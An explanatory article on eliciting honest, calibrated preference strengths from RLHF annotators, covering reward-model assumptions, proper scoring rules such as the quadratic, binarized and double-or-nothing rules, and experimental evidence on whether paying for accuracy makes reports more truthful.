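# Paying annotators for honest, calibrated preference strengths

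## What annotators report, and what a graded label can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on human judgements. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response. They then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. The method is useful where no program can check a response, as with the tone of a letter or the tact of advice.

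Developers pay annotators, often by the hour, to judge responses. Many developers ask annotators not only which response is better but also how sure they are, or how much better it is. Any answer that includes more than the choice itself is a graded label. Nobody can look up whether "much better" was true, and a flat wage pays the same for a careless answer as for a careful one. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules for this problem. Proper scoring rules pay people for reporting a probability, and pay most on average when the report matches their true belief. Peer prediction pays people based on the statistical relation between their reports and other people's, so it doesn't require a known answer. Whether either method can get honest graded labels from annotators depends on what a graded label measures, which the scales in use leave unclear.

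### How developers collect a comparison

A comparison is one task in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and judges which response is better. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes ungraded comparisons. Sixteen annotators read pairs of research reports in full, picked one from each pair with no ties allowed, and gave their main reason in one to three sentences. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

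The most common technique, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is a Likert scale, a row of ordered steps that annotators mark. A five-point version runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point version has no tie, so annotators must favor A or B. *ResponseRank* (2025) lists other formats researchers have tried: a slider from −1 to 1 whose distance from zero represents the difference in reward, a method that asks which of two comparisons is easier to decide, and one in which people sort items into tiers and then state how far apart the tiers are.

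*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-step scale from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better), with no zero, and justified their answers in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but not use language models. The guidelines defined "slightly better" as a difference of up to one point on a separate five-point helpfulness rating, "better" as one to two points, and "much better" as two or more. For each comparison, NVIDIA kept the three answers that agreed most, dropped the comparison if even those lay more than two steps apart, and otherwise rounded their average. The paper reports high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this was measured after the filtering, so it is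 weak evidence of how much the annotators originally agreed.

Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone reduces the scale to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

### How comparisons train a reward model

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives as the basis of the most common training objective. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

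P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give A an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises that chance to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3.9 to 98%. Training fits the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. By the same formula, if a fraction p of choices go to A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Without grades, then, how often annotators choose A is the only evidence of how much better it is.

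*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out the usual reading, in which the randomness in a choice comes from drawing an annotator out of a population. Each annotator has a fixed but biased view of both responses and always picks the one they rate higher. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the biases have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with the same spread on every comparison. The frequency of a preference can therefore stand in for its size only if people's tastes vary equally widely on every comparison, which they don't.

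### Three quantities on one slider

A mark on a slider between A and B can mean at least three things. Confidence is the probability an annotator gives to a stated event, such as "an expert would choose A". Preference strength is how much better one response is than the other, on a scale where differences can be added and compared. Population share is the fraction of annotators in a population who would choose A.

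A hypothetical annotator compares four pairs of responses, A and B. In the first pair, the responses are identical except that B contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, A gives accurate health information and B gives dangerously wrong advice. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses these two cases to argue that choice frequencies misstate importance. In the third, A and B recommend different doses of a drug, and the annotator cannot tell which dose is dangerous. In the fourth, both responses are competent poems. The numbers below are invented for illustration and give preference strength in units of one spelling correction.

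| Comparison | Confidence that an expert would choose A | Population share choosing A | Bradley–Terry gap from that share | Preference strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling error in B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Dangerous advice in B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 200 |
| Two drug doses | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.4 | +200 or −200 |
| Two poems | no agreed expert | 0.60 | 0.4 | 15 |

The spelling correction and the medical correction get the same reward gap, although the medical one matters two hundred times as much. Hardly anyone prefers misspelled text, so tastes vary very little and a trivial improvement wins nearly every vote. Collecting more votes would not help, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically hold only one comparison per pair anyway. They also prove that no training method that uses only "A beat B" data can always pick out the model a developer would most prefer,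 because such data do not show which improvements are worth giving up others for.

In the drug-dose example, a single slider value does not separate confidence from strength. An annotator who averages over the two possibilities gets 0.55 × 200 − 0.45 × 200 = 20, a modest preference for A. Someone certain of a modest improvement would also mark 20, so the mark doesn't show that only the first annotator needs an expert's help.

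The example of the poems shows how confidence differs from population share. A 60–40 split might come from sixty people who firmly prefer A and forty who firmly prefer B, or from a hundred people who would each choose A 60% of the time. Pairwise choices cannot distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when annotators differ, pairwise choices never identify the distribution of their preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

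Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, measured two of these things separately. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks, on matters such as irony and moral permissibility, and asked 117 people for a judgement on a scale from 0 to 100 and then, on a second slider, for their confidence in that judgement. Over 2,685 trials, people often reported high confidence in intermediate answers. A person could be sure that a remark was fairly supportive. On some items about irony the answers clustered at both ends of the scale, again with high confidence, much as people split over the colours of the photograph known as The Dress while each is certain of what they see. A mark near the middle is therefore poor evidence of doubt. (The participants earned a flat 15 dollars an hour, so nothing rewarded an accurate confidence report either.)

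People who have only one scale probably use it for both. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 comparisons they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%). So a scale worded in terms of strength seems to carry some information about how repeatable a choice is. But the sample is very small. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, and that figure doesn't account for all the judgements coming from only ten people.

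### What could make a report right or wrong

A payment rule needs something to check a report against, and here the three quantities part ways.

A confidence report can be read as the probability of an event if the requester names one, such as an expert choosing A. The requester can check these reports by mixing in gold questions, which are comparisons for which they already have a trusted expert answer. A single report of 0.8 is not refuted when the expert chooses B, since that should happen one time in five. A set of reports is calibrated if, among events to which the annotator gives probability p, a fraction p occur. An annotator who says 0.8 on fifty gold questions is calibrated at that level if they are right on forty, and overconfident if they are right on thirty-one. Calibration alone doesn't make reports useful, because if the order of the responses is random, an annotator who always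 answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but provides no information. Proper scoring rules can be applied to confidence reports only if the event is stated. "How sure are you?" doesn't state one, so the annotator might take it to mean an expert's verdict, the majority's, or their own choice next week, and honest answers to those differ.

Population share is a real quantity that the requester can estimate by asking more people. The estimate is rough at ordinary sample sizes. With 25 annotators and a true share of 0.60, the standard error is about ten percentage points. The share also measures which response annotators choose, which may not be the better one. If most of them prefer a fluent response that recommends a dangerous dose, an accurate forecast of the share will favor that response.

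No later event shows whether the medical correction was worth 200 spelling corrections or 150, so a scoring rule has no outcome to compare with a reported preference strength. Consistency gives a partial check, since A should beat C by 5 if A beats B by 3 and B beats C by 2. But an annotator who doubles every number passes the same test. Whitfill and Slocum note that the steps of a Likert scale cannot even be added this way, because nobody has fixed how many "slightly betters" make a "much better". A requester who wants strength therefore has to tie the number to some sacrifice, for instance by asking what the improvement is worth in money.

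### Signals, effort and honest reporting

Economic models of annotation start with an annotator's signal, which is what they privately learn by examining a comparison. Getting this signal takes effort. Suppose that examining a comparison properly costs an annotator the equivalent of 20 cents and raises their chance of matching the expert from 0.5 to 0.8. Under a flat wage, the annotator is 20 cents better off guessing. A bonus for matching the expert makes the work worthwhile only if it exceeds 20 / 0.3, or about 67 cents.

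An easy signal is an answer that an annotator can get without effort and that others can get too. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) models the extreme case, a signal that every annotator sees without effort and that is unrelated to quality. Response length is close to this extreme. A language model's choice is a harder case, because everybody can copy it and it is often right.

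A payment rule is incentive-compatible if honest reporting maximises an annotator's expected payment, given stated assumptions. When pay depends on a gold question, honesty can be best whatever the other annotators do. When pay depends on other annotators' reports, designers usually prove the weaker property that the rule has a truthful equilibrium, in which nobody gains by misreporting as long as everyone else is honest. If judging takes effort, the definition must also require that nobody gains by skipping the examination while the others carry it out. A rule with a truthful equilibrium may also have an uninformative one, in which reports ignore the signals but nobody gains by being the only one to change. For example, if a rule pays for agreement and everyone else marks the left-hand response "much better", an annotator who reads the responses and reports a different judgment earns less.

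### Three ways a graded label fails

An annotator may label a pair without reading the responses. The label then depends on habit, or on the responses' position or length, rather than on their content. Tiredness has much the same effect as laziness. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists annotator fatigue and strategic answering among the reasons a label may not reveal a preference. Gold questions can expose careless labeling, at least when the careful answer differs from the one an annotator would give without effort.

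An annotator may compare two responses carefully, form a view, and report something else. For example, an annotator who thinks A is much better may report "slightly better" because they expect the vendor to penalise labels far from the average. Gold questions don't catch this reliably, because the annotator still picks the right response and misreports only the strength of the preference. The remedy is an incentive-compatible payment rule, which makes honest reporting the annotator's best strategy.

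An annotator may also read the responses, report honestly, and still use the scale differently from the next person. On the probability scale, this appears as miscalibration, such as being right 70% of the time when "90% sure". On a strength scale, one person's "better" is another's "much better". The NVIDIA data probably contain an example. Labels from annotators at the vendor Scale AI peaked near −2 and +2, while labels for the multilingual comparisons, from the vendor Translated, peaked near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that one vendor may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the real differences between responses smaller.

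A bonus for honesty doesn't improve the reports of an annotator who is already honest. Feedback on past gold questions can teach annotators what 90% should mean, and a scoring rule gives them a reason to learn it. For preference strengths, a requester can rescale the numbers afterwards. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's numbers by that annotator's standard deviation. This assumes that the annotators saw similar material and that each used the scale consistently throughout. It also makes the numbers of an annotator who never looked at the material resemble everyone else's.

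### Whether there is a preference to elicit

All of this assumes that the annotator has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that developers should check this before considering how to combine answers. They place answers on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which come from people who have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. Further along are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they carry some information but shift with the wording. At the far end are genuine preferences, which hold across time and phrasing. Measurement artefacts, such as a misread scale, are faults of the instrument or its use.

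Their four diagnostics test whether an annotator answers consistently when the same item is repeated later, when the question is reworded, when the pair is shown in the opposite order, and across items that depend on the same value. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" passes all four, even if a colleague takes it to mean "comforting".

They applied two of the tests to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they identified 44 cases in which an annotator had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart on a hundred-point scale. One annotator scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They sorted the cases by their own reading of the content, and because they looked only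 at inconsistent cases, the counts don't show how common each type is among annotators' answers in general.

In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, and three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person rated one version of a request to defeat a reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0.

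The paper's broader prevalence figures need more caution. It counts 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs as inconsistent, but this includes four pairs of prompts that the researchers expected people to rate differently. Their stricter count is 78 of 673, or 11.6%. For PRISM, the main text gives 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, but an appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933 at the same similarity threshold.

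PluriHarms computed an inconsistency ratio for each annotator by dividing the variance of the person's ratings within one theme of harm by the variance in random sets of their ratings. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. The paper then drew repeated samples of five annotators and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the line between harmful and harmless. Filtering out the high-inconsistency annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did.

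When the filter flips a verdict, it does not necessarily correct it, because there is no true harm label to check either majority against. The filter removes the more lenient annotators, so it would move verdicts even if everybody held firm views. The ratio is also open to doubt, because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and an annotator who separates them sharply will have a high variance within it. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. Both datasets also consist of ratings of single items, and the researchers grant that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task.

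*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to that task. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then justified their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many defended the wrong text. However, the page did not show the two responses side by side, so the result reflects memory as much as preference. A person can prefer a response for a good reason and forget its wording a minute later. Some of those who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

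Inattention could also explain all of these inconsistencies, and it is the explanation that pay could address. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content rather than at random. This answers the objection only partly, because an annotator can read an attention check and still rush through other items. A better test would give annotators the same repeated items under flat pay and under pay that rewards care. If the greeting still scored 10 one day and 100 another when pay rewarded care, inattention would be a poor explanation.

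An annotator with no preference can still report honestly by giving a preference strength of zero or a probability of 0.5. A forced choice doesn't allow this, so the annotator picks at random and the training data records the pick as a preference. A graded label does allow it, and a payment rule that makes 0.5 the best report for an annotator who has no idea would remove some of that noise.

Pay cannot give annotators a preference they lack, and a bonus for consistency could make matters worse. An annotator who learns that consistent answers to repeated items earn money can adopt a private rule, such as always choosing the longer response, and stay consistent across time, wording and order without holding any view. When people form their preferences while answering, higher stakes may lead them to weigh more considerations, but developers still have to specify in the guidelines which considerations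 should count. The annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" is already attentive, honest and consistent, so a bonus would change their label only if it paid them to report somebody else's reading of the word.

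## Paying for confidence when the right answer is known

On a gold question, the annotator reports a probability q that the expert chose A, and the requester pays by a formula that uses only q and the expert's choice. The formula is a proper scoring rule if, for every p, an annotator who believes the probability is p expects to earn the most by reporting q = p.

### Why the payment has to be curved

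The obvious formula isn't proper. Suppose the requester pays q dollars if the expert chose A and 1 − q dollars if the expert chose B, so that a report of 0.7 earns either 70 cents or 30 cents. The expected payment is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

The expected payment is a straight line in q. When p is above 0.5, it rises with q, so the annotator expects to earn the most by reporting 1. An annotator who is 60% sure expects 52 cents from the honest report and 60 cents from claiming certainty. Annotators who maximize their expected pay will report only 0 or 1, so the requester learns which answer they favor but not how confident they are.

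The quadratic rule, which dates from Brier's work in 1950, subtracts the squared error from the prize. The annotator earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the expert chose A and 1 − q² if the expert chose B. The expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q = p. Because the scoring rule is curved, each further step toward certainty gains the annotator less if they turn out right and loses them more if they turn out wrong. The expected gain and loss balance exactly when the report matches the annotator's true belief.

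The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the expert chose A and ln(1 − q) if the expert chose B, usually plus a constant so that most payments are positive. The slope of the expected payment is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero at q = p. An annotator who reports 1 and is wrong owes an infinite amount, so the requester has to forbid reports of 0 and 1.

### A ten-point misreport costs almost nothing

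By the same algebra, a misreport lowers an annotator's expected pay by only the prize times the squared difference between their reported and actual confidence. An annotator who is 80% sure expects 84% of the prize for reporting 0.8 and 83% for reporting 0.7.

Suppose a vendor pays a dollar per comparison, plus a bonus of up to 20 cents on gold questions. One comparison in ten is a gold question, and annotators can't tell which ones are. The table shows how this scheme affects an annotator whose true belief is always 0.8.

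| Report | Expected share of the prize | Cost on one gold question | Cost over 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 0.2 cents | 2 cents |
| 0.6 or 1.0 | 80% | 0.8 cents | 8 cents |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.8 cents | 18 cents |

This annotator would lose 18 cents on a hundred dollars' worth of work by answering 0.5 every time, and would not have to read anything.

The quadratic rule is also an expensive way to buy effort. In the earlier example, examining a comparison cost an annotator the equivalent of 20 cents and raised their chance of matching the expert from 0.5 to 0.8, so a plain bonus for matching had to exceed 67 cents. Under the quadratic rule, examining raises the expected payment only from 75% to 84% of the prize. The prize would therefore have to exceed $2.22, even if every comparison were a gold question, and an annotator who answered 0.5 without looking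 would collect $1.67 of it.

Healy proves in *ExpEcon Methods*, course slides updated in March 2026, that the quadratic rule has the strongest worst-case incentive among rules that pay between zero and a fixed prize. Any proper rule in this range that penalizes misreports more than the quadratic rule does at some beliefs must penalize them less at others. For example, suppose a logarithmic rule limits reports to between 0.01 and 0.99 and pays from zero to the full prize. An annotator who believes 0.8 but reports 0.7 loses, on average, about 0.6% of the prize, while one who believes 0.99 but reports 0.89 loses about 1.8%. Under the quadratic rule, both lose 1%. A requester who wants stronger incentives at every belief has to raise the prize or ask for less precision.

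### The report is a forecast of the label

A scoring rule rewards an honest probability for whatever event decides the payment. On a gold question comparing responses A and B, that event is the expert's recorded choice, which may not be the better response. Suppose an annotator is 90% sure that A is better and thinks the expert picks the better response 80% of the time. The chance that the expert chose A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so reporting 0.74 pays best. If the annotator also suspects that the expert likes long answers, and B is longer, the best report is even lower.

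A requester who trusts the experts may want annotators to forecast the experts' answers, but this is less desirable where annotators can legitimately disagree. An annotator who prefers the second of two poems but knows that the expert prefers the first earns most by forecasting the expert's choice, so their own preference is never recorded.

When the right answer is a majority label, the honest forecast also depends on how many people vote. Suppose an annotator believes that 60% of the population would choose A. The probability that one randomly drawn person chooses A is then 0.60, but the probability that a majority does is 0.68 for five randomly drawn people and 0.85 for twenty-five. The annotator's view of the responses is the same in all three cases, so the higher probabilities don't indicate a stronger preference.

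If the requester wants the population share, the payment should depend on the share itself or on one random person's choice. Healy notes that the person answering sees these as different questions. Someone asked for the share may have a range of values in mind, and a quadratic payment on the share elicits the average of that range.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The derivation so far assumes that annotators care only about their average payment. Many people would accept a lower average to reduce the risk of a small payment. Under the quadratic rule, they can do this by moving their report toward 0.5, which brings the two possible payments closer together. For example, someone who is 80% sure and values a payment at its square root does best by reporting about 0.74 instead of 0.8.

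Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, removed this problem by having the score determine the annotator's chance of winning a fixed prize. The requester computes the squared error, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and pays the prize if the error is smaller than the number. A report of 0.8 therefore has a 96% chance of winning if the expert chose A and a 36% chance if the expert chose B. Since the only outcomes are winning the prize or not, annotators who want it should maximize their chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's predictions were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic rule.

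The binarized rule still needs people to weight the two chances by their own belief, as in 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Another method avoids this step by using a list of 100 rows. Row r offers a choice between the prize if the expert chose A and an r% chance of the prize. The annotator states a probability q, the requester draws a row at random, and the annotator gets the bet on the expert if r% is at most q and the lottery otherwise. A false q gives the annotator the worse option on some rows and improves none, so honesty is best even for someone who can't combine probabilities. Economists call versions of this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, or BDM. Its drawback is a weaker incentive, since a misreport now lowers the chance of winning by only half the squared error. Saying 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers it by half a percentage point.

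### Double or nothing

Requesters can offer stronger incentives if they ask for less precise reports of confidence. Shah and Zhou's *Double or Nothing* (2015) lets crowdsourcing workers skip questions they are unsure of, and pays a bonus that depends on the gold questions. The bonus starts at a set amount. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, where T is the confidence above which the requester wants an answer. Skipping a gold question leaves the bonus unchanged, and answering one incorrectly reduces it to zero. A worker with confidence p expects a multiplier of p/T from answering and 1 from skipping, so they should answer exactly when p is greater than T.

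With T at one half, each correct answer doubles the bonus, which gives the method its name. That setting would be useless for comparisons, because nobody is less than 50% confident in the response they favour. A threshold of 0.75 makes more sense. With three gold questions and a top bonus of 64 cents, the bonus starts at 27 cents and rises to 36, 48 and 64 cents after one, two and three correct answers. An annotator who guesses on all three averages 8 cents. Answering a gold question at 55% confidence lowers the expected bonus by 27%, a far stronger deterrent than the quadratic rule.

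Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only incentive-compatible rule of its kind that pays nothing to someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. They also extend it to stated levels of confidence. For example, a requester might offer three buttons. "Unsure" leaves the bonus unchanged, "fairly sure" multiplies it by 1.25 if the answer is right and 0.5 if it is wrong, and "certain" multiplies it by 4/3 if right and zero if wrong. The best choice is "fairly sure" for confidence between 67% and 86%, and "certain" above that.

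In trials covering more than 900 worker-task pairs, Shah and Zhou found significantly lower error rates than under ordinary payment, for the same or less money. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people worked harder, because a rule that persuades people to skip questions they would have got wrong should reduce errors even if they work no harder.

The rule has two weaknesses for annotation. First, an annotator who skips everything keeps the 27 cents without reading anything, while one who examines all three comparisons and reaches 80% confidence on each expects only about 33 cents. Second, risk aversion matters again, because answering all three at 80% confidence leaves a 49% chance of losing everything. An annotator whose utility is the square root of the payment would skip a comparison unless they were at least 87% sure.

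### What people did when they saw the payoffs

All these rules are proper in theory, but people may not report honestly under them. In the most thorough test of whether they do, the binarized rule did badly. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, ran the test with students at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen, along with the chance, such as 3 in 10, that a random draw would select the red one. They then used a slider to report the probability of red. Repeating the number they had just read was the honest answer and gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize.

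About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. The versions used the same rule, prize and urns but differed in what participants learned about the payoffs. Everyone read that the most accurate guess would give the largest chance of winning. The researchers counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

| What participants learned about payoffs | False reports, all rounds | When the stated chance was 50% | At other stated chances |
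|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning beside the slider, and feedback after each round | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No payoff numbers | 21.7% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
| A description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |

Showing people exactly how the rule rewarded honesty roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Most of these were too far off to be slips of the mouse. The average false report with full information was off by 17 percentage points, and when the stated chance was not 50%, 40.6% of reports were off by more than five points.

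Many of the false reports moved toward 50%. When the stated chance was not 50%, 28.3% of reports with full information lay between the stated chance and 50%, compared with 5.8% when participants saw no payoff numbers. The payoff numbers may explain this shift. If the true chance of red is 80%, lowering the report from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Losing five points to gain fifteen looks attractive to anyone who overlooks that red is four times as likely. One participant explained that they began at 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. This fits the theory behind the binarized rule, but the rule's failure still needs another explanation.

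The calculator worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report, so participants no longer had to combine the chances themselves. This helps to separate the causes of false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that, at stated chances other than 50%, failure to combine the chances accounts for about 25% of false reports. Confusion about the task, which also affected people who saw no payoffs, accounts for about 38%, and some other feature of the incentives accounts for the remaining 37%. A likely candidate is hedging, meaning trying to do fairly well whichever urn came up.

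In another version, participants started without payoff numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.1% in the last two. In those last two rounds, when the stated chance was not 50%, 27.5% of reports had moved toward the nearer extreme and only 8.7% toward the centre. Payoff feedback evidently made people less accurate but not more cautious. Danz and colleagues take the result as further evidence of a pull toward the centre, but their own breakdown supports only part of that reading.

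The later stages of each round are closer to annotators' work, because the right probability is no longer shown on the screen. Participants saw one ball and then another from the selected urn, and revised their report each time. When the correct probability was between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, participants with full payoff information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without it. The researchers also repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, in which people estimate their own chance of coming first in a group of four. Men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women did when participants saw no payoff numbers. The gap was 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when they saw the numbers. A requester who shows annotators payoff numbers could likewise miss a real difference between two groups.

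Danz and colleagues also tested the incentives without mentioning beliefs. They showed 162 participants the payoffs of the binarized rule as a list of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, and told them that the red ticket would count with a 20% chance, or in another question 30%. If the rule works as intended, most people should pick the pair with the highest chance of winning. When the chance was 20%, 50.6% of participants chose a pair nearer the centre than the best one and 19.8% chose one nearer the extreme, so at most three in ten picked the best pair. When the chance was 30%, at most 43% did.

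The participants who saw no payoff numbers were playing for the same $8 under the same rule as those who did, so this experiment doesn't show that paying for beliefs is worse than not paying. Participants reported more honestly when they took the researchers' word that honesty was best than when they could use the numbers to look for a better strategy.

### Whether the finding holds up

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the centre. This rules out some errors of analysis but does not show whether the bias holds for other people or other screens. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's (2024) review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, concluded more broadly that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports. In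 their 2022 paper, information about payoffs under the quadratic rule had raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%.

Healy reports in his slides that he and John Kagel could not reproduce the result, which is the main challenge to it. They put students at Ohio State University into teams of two and had each team agree on a report through a chat window, so that the researchers could look for plans to misreport. Some participants had the binarized rule, some the list of 100 choices, and some no payoff details. Ten of the roughly sixty teams under the binarized rule discussed the numbers on the payoff calculator, mostly on questions they couldn't answer. The researchers who coded the chats found only one team that departed from a belief it had stated. Among participants working alone, 96.6% of those under the binarized rule gave the correct answer when it was 60%, compared with 92.1% of those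 without payoff details. When the correct answer was 50%, the figures were 84.8% and 93.7%.

These easy questions are a weak test of the original claim. Danz and colleagues found the extra false reports when the stated chance was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, but a correct answer of 50% or 60% leaves little or no room for a pull toward the centre. Healy's team ran a follow-up online with about 100 American adults in each of five groups and again did not find the effect. But Healy lists at least six differences between the follow-up and the original, including the participants, the illustrations, the size of the payoffs and the use of a text box instead of a slider.

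Healy suggests that the payoff numbers may have distracted the Pittsburgh students from the true probability, because the numbers changed with every movement of the slider and the probability was shown in small type on the screen. This is more plausible than his other suggestion, that clicking on a slider produces inexact answers. Inexact clicking can't be the whole explanation, because the Pittsburgh students who saw no payoff numbers used a slider too and made half as many false reports.

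Healy's team also tried the linear rule, under which anyone more than 50% sure earns the most on average by claiming certainty. Only one of more than thirty participants mentioned this in the chat, and their partner dismissed it. A few more people reported 0 or 100 when working alone, but the teams behaved no differently. If people stay honest under a rule that pays them to exaggerate, the mathematics of a proper rule is probably not what keeps them honest under the others, at least over an hour in a laboratory. Annotators who do the same task for months have more time to notice that exaggerating pays.

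Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, has registered a further test that asks people about outcomes in the UK National Lottery, where the true odds are known. The test includes the bare choice between lotteries, which Healy's experiments left out.

Hiding the payoffs doesn't remove every distortion. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, followed the advice to withhold payoff numbers and still found reports drawn toward an uninformative default, the probability each answer would have if all the options shown were equally likely. In one experiment, people estimated their chance of ranking first in a group of four. When the question offered two options, first or not first, their average estimate was 38%. When it asked for the chance of each of the four ranks, the average for first place was 22%. Zihlmann models a report as a weighted average of the true belief and the default, here 50% or 25%.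 If the weight is the same in both versions, these averages imply a weight of about 0.64 on the default and a true average belief of about 17%. For annotators, adding a "tie" option to A and B would move the default from a half to a third, which could change their reported confidence even if their beliefs stayed the same.

### Paying against not paying

Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and the BDM mechanism with asking people what they believe, without rewarding accuracy. Both payment rules took participants more time and effort without clearly improving accuracy. Errors were systematically larger under the binarized rule than with unrewarded questions, and BDM also did somewhat worse. People who were good at reasoning about probability made smaller errors under BDM, but not under the binarized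 rule. An earlier online comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), had found no difference in average accuracy between the same two rules and a flat fee, so the evidence against the binarized rule is now somewhat stronger.

These comparisons concern induced beliefs, where the researchers supply the probability or the information that determines it. They therefore can't test the best argument for paying annotators, which is that annotators might not otherwise bother to read two long responses and form a belief worth reporting.

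A companion lecture in Healy's *ExpEcon Methods* collects studies for and against paying people for accuracy. Several found that payment brought probability judgements closer to the correct ones, made them less noisy, or stopped people from falling back on answers of 50% or 100%. Burfurd and Wilkening (2022) found that payment reduced errors among people with a basic grasp of how evidence should change a probability. Among people without it, payment made no difference when the evidence called for a change, and made their answers worse when the evidence was irrelevant. By contrast, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) found that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to one more often when they weren't paid for accuracy. Healy and Kagel's results may reconcile these findings. Participants without payoff details did just as well as others on easy questions but worst on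 hard ones. Healy takes this to mean that the details distract people from a simple task but may help them concentrate on a difficult one.

Unpaid answers are also less reliable when people have a reason to distort them. Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue found in *Belief elicitation under competing motivations* that people who gave nothing in a donation experiment reported that giving was rare, and that a simple payment for accuracy didn't reduce the bias. An annotator who expects the vendor to favour confident staff has a similar motive to overstate their confidence. The bonus is unlikely to outweigh that motive, since a ten-point exaggeration costs the annotator only a fifth of a cent under the quadratic rule.

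### What to tell annotators

The question should name the exact event annotators are forecasting, as in "How likely is it that our expert chose A?" The instructions should say that an honest probability earns the highest average bonus, and that 50% is the right answer for someone who has examined both responses and still can't tell which the expert chose.

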